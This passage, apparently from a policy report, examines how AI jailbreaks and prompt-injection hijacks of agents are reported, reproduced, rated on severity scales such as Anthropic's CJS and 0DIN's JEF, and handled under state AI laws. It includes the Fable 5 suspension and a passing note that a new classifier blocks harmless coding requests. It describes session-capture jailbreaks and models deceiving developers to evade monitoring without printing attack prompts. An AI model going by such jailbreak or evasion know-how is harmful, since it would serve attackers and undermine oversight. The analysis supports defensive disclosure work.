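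Only eleven policies addressed jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them, compared with ten of the fourteen that addressed prompt injection. Vendors were most willing to accept AI flaws described in ordinary security terms, such as access to another customer's data. If an injection takes over a session, the finder might therefore do better to report it as unauthorised access to the victim's files than as a jailbreak.

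The study covers policy changes up to August 2025, so it predates the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes described above. It also leaves out most small businesses with an off-the-shelf chatbot on their website, although these are deployers too. The team later presented the work at the USENIX Security conference. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) uses the same sample and headline figures, so the two publications count as one study.

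### An unanswered report

Rich Barton-Cooper is one finder who ran into these gaps. In September 2025, he was generating examples of AI misbehaviour to train monitoring systems when he realised that the prompt he was using could be turned into a universal jailbreak. With small changes, it worked on three of four frontier models without being adjusted for each one.

A finder in this position has several companies to tell, each with its own rules. xAI, as it was then called, directed people to report model issues to a safety email address. In October, Barton-Cooper sent a report there with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

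Later Grok models have resisted the jailbreak much better. The company may have acted on the report, or general improvements to its safeguards may have been enough. Without a reply, the finder cannot tell which happened, and neither can anyone trying to work out when the company learned of the problem.

This is one case, told by a researcher who is campaigning for better channels, and a neglected inbox could explain it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the developer may instead have wanted to avoid creating a written record of its model's risks. Legal scholars have warned that such a record could later help someone suing the developer for negligence. There is no direct evidence that this happened here. If the incentive is real, a law that requires developers to disclose what they know could make some of them more reluctant to look for risks.

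Personal contacts help but do not solve the problem. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, but Gleave reports that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

### Reproducing a jailbreak

Once a report reaches the right team, the team has to confirm it. An engineer can reproduce many software bugs by following the finder's steps. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a real jailbreak may fail when the developer tries it.

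If a jailbreak works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a jailbreak works 1 time in 20, a developer who tries it ten times has only about a 40% chance of seeing it work, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. A team that closes the report after a few tries could easily dismiss a jailbreak that an attacker with an automated script would find useful.

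OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires that an agent hijack work at least 50% of the time. This keeps out flukes, but it could also exclude serious cases of session capture. Suppose text planted on a web page takes over an agent 70% of the time, and in 60% of those cases the effect lasts long enough for the agent to carry out the harmful action. The full attack then works 42% of the time, which is below the threshold. If 1,000 agents read the page, about 420 users would still be victims.

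The developer also needs to recreate the conditions. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and the finder's location. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to an open text box. In session capture, the whole session is part of the attack, so the developer would also want the full exchange, including any tool results and saved memories, and the two success rates needed to calculate persistence.

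The person reporting a jailbreak and the developer may agree on what happened but disagree about how serious it is. Developers usually grade reports themselves, although the Frontier Model Forum is consulting on a shared scale until December 21, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### One jailbreak, several developers

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to tell all of them. Participants in Anthropic's private bounty need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally ambiguous whether someone who has signed such an agreement can report the same jailbreak to a second developer.

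Anthropic takes the opposite position in its public policies, where it asks finders to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict them from doing so. The same person could therefore be encouraged or forbidden to warn OpenAI, depending on which Anthropic programme received the report.

A developer that receives a report can share it with other developers, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to do so. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because the Forum's exchanges are private, but a finder can't rely on a process that nobody outside the Forum can check.

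FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system intended to spare the finder this work. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that the existing forms had 7 to 53 fields and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. A finder who wanted to warn everyone affected had to give much the same information several times in different formats.

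FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. The finder can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required. The system then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on the models named in it. The finder chooses who gets the report, or downloads it and sends it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

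One possible recipient is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security response team review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE identifier and publish a note about it. For a jailbreak that works across several models, this would bring in a coordinator that none of the developers controls.

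Much of this is still a plan. When the team released FLARE-AI on July 1, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers have used prototypes to report real flaws, and the team changed the form in response. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

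Easier delivery does not oblige a recipient to reply, and a company that ignores email could also ignore a standard report. FLARE-AI also does not prepare submissions for particular regulators, although some of the organisations that receive its reports may forward them.

### Repair and publication

The developer of a model usually cannot prove that a jailbreak is fixed by pointing to corrected code, so it has to rely on testing. If the developer runs a reported jailbreak n times after a fix and it never works, the developer can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes roughly 300 failed attempts in a row, and the result applies only to the version of the attack that the developer tested, which an attacker can reword.

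A jailbreak that rarely works may still be enough to take over a session. Suppose a fix stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and may not need to get through again in that session. Monitoring should catch many people who try this, but a blocking rate can still sound more reassuring than it is.

A developer might block the reported jailbreak while leaving the model just as likely to keep complying after a different one succeeds. To check for this, testers would need to start from sessions in which a jailbreak has already worked. The developer could truthfully say it has "fixed the jailbreak" without disclosing whether it has reduced persistence.

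Deciding when to end an embargo on a jailbreak is difficult. A software embargo can naturally end when the patch is released, but a jailbreak has no equivalent moment if variants still work or if another developer's model has the same weakness.

There is therefore a reasonable case for keeping some details of a jailbreak secret longer than those of a software vulnerability. The private bounties' blanket confidentiality terms, which cover a jailbreak's existence as well as its method, are harder to justify. Under those terms, the developer alone decides whether deployers or governments ever hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but allowing a general account after a fix or a set period. Their proposal would also let finders tell governments and other affected developers. Eventually, they would have an independent clearinghouse manage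 the process.

Barton-Cooper's general account of a jailbreak, published in 2026, left out the prompt. But other researchers had already documented every technique the prompt used, and it was effective because it combined them. A finder in that position has to guess how much a capable reader could reconstruct from even a general account.

Strict secrecy can also backfire. Some finders post jailbreaks on social media because they want credit, do not know where to report them or refuse to sign an NDA. One person who commented on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty was interested in the work but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. One comment is not enough to tell how many finders stay away, but the developer loses a source of information each time one does.

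### Legal protection for finders

Trying to get harmful answers from a model generally breaks the developer's usage policy, even if the person plans to report the result. Software companies often address this with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that didn't.

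That figure probably overstates the protection for work on jailbreaks, since a policy with a safe harbour can still exclude such work. Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and decides for itself whether they acted in good faith. But its 2025 policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models, even though Anthropic invites people in the same policy to email jailbreaks. A cautious lawyer might well advise someone who finds a jailbreak not to assume that the promise applies.

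In January, HackerOne introduced a safe harbour specifically for AI research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that companies adopting it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to sue. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. This would remove much of the uncertainty, but only at companies that adopt it and only for systems they own or control.

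A developer can authorise testing only on its own systems. This limit matters most for prompt injection, because testing whether a web page can take over an agent may require using another company's website, email service or software tools. OpenAI requires people who test the connections between its agents and third-party tools to follow those third parties' terms. A company's promise to researchers also does not bind prosecutors.

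Some evidence is illegal to keep. If a jailbreak makes an image model produce child sexual abuse material, saving the output as proof may be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept reports involving this material and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that wider questions about researchers' liability remain open.

Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove that it exists. This rule is sensible for the clinic's booking system, where opening one stranger's record is proof enough. One prohibited answer likewise proves a jailbreak, but to prove that the jailbreak has captured the session, the finder has to keep asking, and each further answer could look like exploitation. A finder who stops early reduces that risk but cannot show the developer how long the jailbreak lasts. Developers could resolve this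 by stating how many follow-up requests a researcher may make and by supplying harmless test questions that the model has been trained to refuse.

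## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Once a developer confirms a jailbreak, someone has to decide how serious it is, because trivial and dangerous flaws call for different warnings. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a jailbreak of Fable 5 and had no common scale for rating it. Several scales now exist, at least in draft, but only one has an obvious place for how long a jailbreak lasts.

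### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive, effective immediately, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models. CNAS writes that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

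On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with the new classifier Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

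CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards used before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both sets extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier reduced the risk and how much it just gave the two sides a way to end the dispute.

In describing the jailbreak, the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", in the words CNAS quotes, while Anthropic emphasized how little the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported at the time, and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. After testing, it settled on "minor". All eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

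Anthropic could not sell its newest model until the government was satisfied, so it had a commercial reason to play the jailbreak down. The government had reason to treat the threat as serious, because it is responsible for national security and had already taken an unprecedented step. Amazon's interests are mixed, because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own.

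Outside observers mostly leaned toward Anthropic's view. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing few details and relied on Anthropic's own comparison with other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who campaign for better reporting of jailbreaks, call it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, considered the jailbreak's severity unresolved.

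Anthropic's comparison showed that weaker models can do the same routine task, which is good evidence about what an attacker would have gained from the reported outputs. But it does not show whether a technique that got past the safeguards for a routine task might also get past them for a dangerous one, and officials could reasonably have worried about that.

The parties argued about how many things the jailbreak unlocked and how dangerous those were. None of them described it as session capture, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether Fable 5 kept complying afterward. The episode shows why developers and governments need a way to rate jailbreaks, but it is not an example of one jailbreak taking over a session.

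### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the programme that gives trusted partners access to Mythos for defensive work.

The scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0 for a finding that is merely informational to CJS-4 for a critical one. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, an assessor adds up scores on four axes:

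- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
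- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Anthropic separates expertise in hacking from expertise in prompting AI models. A jailbreak that requires a very skilled prompter but produces work that impresses a professional hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

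Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The total sets a minimum level, which an assessor may raise if the scores seem to understate the danger but may not lower. The reasons Anthropic gives for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need its own response, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known flaws. The list is open-ended, so an assessor could also raise the level because a jailbreak takes over the session, but the draft has no instruction to check for this.

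The same jailbreak can score differently at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have been very serious. Today any scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain from the same jailbreak would be zero.

A zero for capability gain also ends the scoring, regardless of the other axes. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak behind the suspension would probably rate CJS-0. The assessor would then not score breadth, the axis most relevant to the worry about what else the technique might unlock. The draft turns Anthropic's side of a recent dispute into a general rule, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic designed the scale to win the argument. Measuring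 what an attacker gains is sensible, and most security teams would want to know it.

Scores also depend on other companies' safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's tests produced 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5. Suppose someone later jailbreaks Fable 5 and gets help that a jailbroken Grok would also give. If the assessor counts the jailbroken Grok as a tool attackers already have, the new jailbreak scores zero. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could be read to include or exclude jailbroken models.

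Discoverability causes a more direct problem for disclosure. It makes sense to score a secret jailbreak lower than a public one when deciding what to fix first. But if a law required warnings only above a certain score, keeping a jailbreak secret could keep its score too low to require a warning. A detailed public warning would also raise the score of the jailbreak it described. A legal threshold would work better if it left out discoverability, or if the assessor had to score the jailbreak as though the method had already leaked.

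### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. The framework also covers cyber jailbreaks and has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Kumari summarises them as capability gain (what restricted ability the jailbreak unlocks), capability scope (how broad or powerful that ability is), ease of deployment, and ease of discovery.

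These axes are very close to Anthropic's, which is unsurprising because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind all belong to the Forum. One apparent difference is that capability scope covers power as well as breadth. An assessor might therefore give the same score to a jailbreak that unlocks many modest abilities and one that unlocks a single very dangerous ability, although the developer might respond to them differently.

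Tom's Hardware compares the framework to CVSS, the severity score for software flaws. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. Adding a measure of persistence would be much easier now than after companies have built their procedures around the current components.

### CNAS's four axes and 0DIN's formula

CNAS proposed its axes on June 26, before the companies had published theirs. It wanted the US government to use them as part of a standing process for handling jailbreaks. The axes are descriptive and have no numbers.

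"Universality" ranges from a single prompt, to many prompts in one field, to many prompts across several fields. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. "Diffusion" measures how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Here CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the prompt itself, which would be useful to anyone writing an advisory because a general description exposes less than a prompt readers can copy.

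The remaining axis, "depth", is whether the jailbreak works in a single-turn conversation, a multi-turn conversation, or long tasks carried out by an agent. None of the other scales here has an equivalent.

0DIN, a bounty programme that buys jailbreaks from researchers, takes a more mathematical approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

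BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT (retargetability) is the share of tested subjects it works on. FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the prohibited answers, from 0 to 1.

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on models from 3 of 5 vendors, on 7 of 10 models and on 2 of 3 subjects, and the answers average 80% for quality. After weighting, vendors contribute 1.5 points, models 1.05, subjects 2 and answer quality 2.4, for a total score of 6.95.

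The formula is easy to check, but its weights are a judgement about what matters. A jailbreak that works on only one of those ten models, but gets perfect answers there on every subject, would score 6.65, slightly less than the example, even if that model were the most capable in the world. This weighting suits a programme that wants to rank techniques by how widely they apply, but it is less suitable for a regulator, who may care mostly about the few models that could do serious damage.

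0DIN measures the quality of answers with standard tests, such as whether the model reproduces the opening of a Harry Potter book or gives usable details about making illegal drugs. To qualify for a bounty, an answer must score at least 70%, or 80% on the Harry Potter test. The jailbreak must also work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which 0DIN considers too likely to violate their own content policies. According to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), 0DIN uses the score to standardise how it prioritises and discloses submissions.

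The four proposals overlap a good deal, although they use different names:

| What the assessor looks at | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks | Fidelity |
| How many tasks or subjects | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality | Retargetability |
| How long an exchange | None | None | Depth | None |
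| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | None | None |
| How easy it is to obtain | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion | None |
| How many developers' models | None | None | None | Vendors and models affected |

Only 0DIN counts how many developers a jailbreak affects. Leaving this out is a serious gap in the other three when it comes to disclosure. A finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has five companies to warn, but Anthropic could give that jailbreak the same rating as one that works only on Fable 5.

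### How the scales compare with CVSS

CVSS also scores a flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, needs an account, or has to trick someone into clicking something. Other questions cover how badly an attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A public formula turns the answers into a number. Under version 3.1, the clinic's booking bug would score 7.5, which counts as high. Anyone can exploit it over the internet without an account, and it exposes patients' records, but it doesn't let an attacker change them or take the system offline.

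CVSS works quite well for prompt injection but badly for misuse. If text planted on a web page takes over a user's agent and sends the user's files to a stranger, the assessor can record a loss of confidentiality in the usual way. But a model that writes malware for a criminal has not leaked anything, lost any data or stopped working, so its impact score could be zero even if the criminal uses the malware to attack a hospital.

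CJS has the opposite weakness because an assessor could give a serious prompt injection a low score, or even a zero that ends the scoring. Anthropic defines capability gain by whether the jailbreak helps with a dangerous cyber task in ways that existing tools do not, and reading a victim's email through a hijacked agent takes no hacking expertise. A company that used one scale for both kinds of report would probably underrate one of them.

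CVSS does not score persistence separately either. An attack that makes a system completely unavailable gets the highest availability rating whether the system recovers when the attack stops or stays down afterward. This is less of a problem for ordinary software, where the vendor normally patches the flaw and the customer can inspect the damage. A user whose AI session was taken over may have no record of the damage to inspect.

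Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws a more general lesson from the history of CVSS, that severity alone is a poor basis for deciding which flaws to fix first. Companies and US federal agencies spent years setting repair deadlines by severity score, although the score did not reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or whether the vulnerable system was exposed to the internet. The newsletter cites research which found that prioritising by severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision process that takes more of this context into account. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

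Any jailbreak scale would have the same problem if people used it alone. Resilient Cyber compares a model that runs a customer service chatbot with one that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could be embarrassing in the first case and ruinous in the second. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences rather than by the technique alone.

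CVSS allows organisations to adjust a score for their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber notes that most never do. Deployers would probably be no more diligent about adjusting jailbreak scores, and they would need more information to do it than most developers currently give them.

### Two jailbreaks that differ only in how long they last

We can test whether a scale measures persistence by using it to rate two jailbreaks that differ only in how long they last. Suppose both work on the same models, succeed equally often on the first request, unlock the same subjects, produce equally good answers and are equally hard to discover. The single-answer jailbreak stops working after one reply, so the attacker has to use it again for the next request. With the session jailbreak, the model keeps answering plain requests until the session ends.

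0DIN's formula gives them the same score. If the inputs match those in the worked example, both get 6.95. The formula doesn't account for anything the model does after the answer that the assessor grades.

The session jailbreak would probably rate higher for depth on CNAS's axes, because it works across a conversation, while the single-answer jailbreak works for one turn. Depth is the closest any of the scales comes to measuring capture, but it describes the kind of exchange in which a jailbreak works and does not record whether one early success carried forward. If somebody automated the single-answer jailbreak and used it throughout a long agent task, an assessor could reasonably give both jailbreaks the same depth rating.

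The result under CJS depends on how the assessor reads three of the axes. Discoverability is the same for both jailbreaks by design. Breadth also looks the same, because Anthropic defines it by the number of targets, tasks and types of attack the technique works on, and the single-answer jailbreak covers all the same ones if the attacker repeats it. But Chema Alonso, a Spanish security specialist, describes the axis in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) as whether a technique works for one prompt, one type of prompt, or everything the attacker asks for afterward. By that description, the session jailbreak is broader. Anthropic's definition does not mention later requests, though Alonso's reading is a natural way to think about the problem.

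Ease of weaponization is a more promising criterion. Anthropic gives a low score to a jailbreak that takes many retries and a high one to a jailbreak that works on the first or second try. Jailbreaks with and without capture score the same if the assessor counts the tries needed for the first answer, but their scores can differ greatly if the assessor counts the tries needed to complete an attack. In the earlier illustration, an attacker who wanted 20 answers needed about 400 attempts without capture and about 58 with it. Anthropic's wording favours counting the tries for the complete attack, since it refers to the effort needed to produce a working attack. However, it also refers to human effort, and a script that makes 400 attempts takes its owner little more effort than one that makes 58.

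Persistence arguably also belongs in capability gain, which Anthropic defines as how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker. One success with the session jailbreak could yield a whole chain of steps, rather than the single step the other jailbreak yields. But the rest of Anthropic's explanation is about the quality of the output, so most assessors would probably not think to count persistence here.

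Two careful people could therefore follow Anthropic's text and disagree about whether persistence counts, and on which axis. Someone who counted it on all three would count the same fact three times. A one-point difference might not change the final level, because the assessor adds the scores and sorts the total into only five levels.

The Forum's components have much the same problem. Assessors could count the attacker's saved effort under ease of deployment and the longer tasks that capture makes possible under capability scope, but neither component specifically measures how long a jailbreak lasts. Unless the final version includes guidance on how to treat later requests, assessors will have to decide for themselves.

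These differences would matter less if persistence had only a small effect on what an attacker could do. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that after a successful jailbreak the model complies with each later request with probability s, and that the first refusal ends the capture. The average number of answers from one break-in, including the first, is then

1 / (1 − s)

On average, the attacker gets two answers at s = 50%, ten at 90%, and a hundred at 99%. The formula assumes a constant probability and independent requests, so real sessions would deviate from it. But it shows that a small change in s affects the number of answers much more near the top of the range than in the middle. A persistence component could reflect this by scoring a jailbreak 0 if it yields about one answer, 1 if it yields about ten, and 2 if it yields about a hundred.

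Developers could instead publish how long a jailbreak's effect lasts beside its severity score. CVSS already has a format for this, since assessors normally publish a short code listing the answer to each question along with the final score. A similar code for a jailbreak could show deployers whether the effect lasted for one reply or the whole session. This would be more useful than a higher score, because someone checking what an agent did after it was taken over needs to know how much of the session to review.

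### Who decides the score

People with different incentives can rate the same jailbreak differently. A developer may prefer a low rating, especially after seeing what happened to Fable 5. A finder may want a high one for the credit or the payment. Officials who would take the blame for an attack have reason to be cautious. These incentives can affect the rating even when everyone is honest, because the axes call for a lot of judgement.

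Anthropic wrote its draft with companies whose own models would be subject to it. Techzine sees the draft as part of a bid to write the rules for the whole industry. The newsletter Resilient Cyber considers it a reasonable start, but argues that a scale controlled by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors that score their own flaws. It would prefer an independent body to take over, and favours OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance and is already developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter acknowledges that its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and so also has an interest in the outcome.

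Moving the scale to an independent body would settle who writes the definitions, but not who applies them to a particular jailbreak. A developer has the best access to its own model and safeguards, while an outsider has less reason to understate what it finds. CNAS proposes that the government reproduce and assess each jailbreak. This would have helped in June, when one side relied on a trusted source and the other complained that it had seen nothing in writing. But a government that has already restricted a model can no longer neutrally assess whether the restriction was justified.

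The choice of scale affects what researchers look for. 0DIN accepts submissions based on the quality of the prohibited answers, which gives researchers who want a bounty a reason to polish one answer but not to spend another day testing whether the model would keep complying. If the industry scales also leave out persistence, developers will receive few reports that measure it, and the lack of data may make it look unimportant.

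### What follows from a score

A severity rating is useful only if it changes how someone responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The company is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

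That example sets a very high threshold and depends on harm that has already begun. The CJS axes measure how much damage a jailbreak could do, not whether anyone is using it. A jailbreak could therefore reach CJS-4 before any attack, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would then respond with the same urgency.

CNAS suggests a wider range of responses. If a jailbreak is mild, the developer patches it. More serious cases might need broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, as a last resort, closing public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. If the method has already spread, this may help more than changing the model. In June the government went almost directly to the last resort for a jailbreak that Anthropic came to consider minor. An agreed rating might not have prevented this, but officials would have had to explain why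 a low-rated jailbreak needed such a strong response, or why they disputed the rating.

Anthropic's most relevant commitment on disclosure is to quickly notify the appropriate US government counterparts when it identifies "significant" jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. The company will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them. The commitment does not tie "significant" to a CJS level, so Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks qualify. The commitment includes no similar promise to deployers or users.

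A single severity threshold would be a poor way to fill that gap. A jailbreak that gives experts dangerous new abilities may need to be reported urgently to the government but not to ordinary users. A prompt injection that quietly controls an office assistant for an afternoon may give the attacker no new hacking ability, and so get a low CJS rating, but its victims urgently need to know which files the assistant opened.

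## When AI laws require a report to a regulator

The severity scales have no legal force. A developer must report a jailbreak to a regulator only if it has led to an event that an AI law defines as reportable, and most of these definitions require serious harm. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models. A jailbreak that takes over a session without hurting anyone probably isn't a reportable incident under any of these laws, but a regulator could still learn of it through other duties they impose.

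### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments on March 27, 2026, to align the law with California's. Earlier descriptions of the RAISE Act may therefore be wrong. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

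All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

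Deployers have no reporting duty under these laws. If a bank's customer service agent runs on another company's model and only the bank notices that an outsider has taken over a session, the bank doesn't have to tell a regulator or the developer. Unless the bank tells the developer anyway, the developer won't know about the takeover and can't report it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
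|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
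| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly public summaries start | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

A report can be very short. On the official forms, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved the developer's own internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain how a jailbreak worked, how long its effect lasted, how many sessions it affected, or whether other companies' models have the same weakness. New York could require more, because the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including information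 about what happened after an incident.

The reports are exempt from public records laws. Officials can share them with other parts of government, and the yearly summaries will contain only anonymous, combined information. None of the three laws requires the developer or the state to warn deployers or users whose sessions an attacker took over.

Members of the public can use the same reporting channels, although officials don't have to review their reports. Someone who finds a jailbreak can therefore report it there if the developer ignores their email, but they would still have to explain why it counts as a critical safety incident.

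### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
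- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

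The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Under the state laws, a risk isn't excluded just because a rival's chatbot would give the same dangerous answer. Anthropic's draft severity scale, by contrast, counts no capability gain from a jailbreak if other available models could do the same.

### An hour-long captured session

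Suppose a user jailbreaks a large developer's public chatbot and keeps control of the session for an hour. The model answers questions it would normally refuse about making a chemical weapon. The developer finds the session in its records the next day. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

The category for model weights doesn't apply because the user only sent messages to the model and never had access to the weights. Even if the user had got a captured agent to steal the weights, the category would apply only if someone died or was injured as a result.

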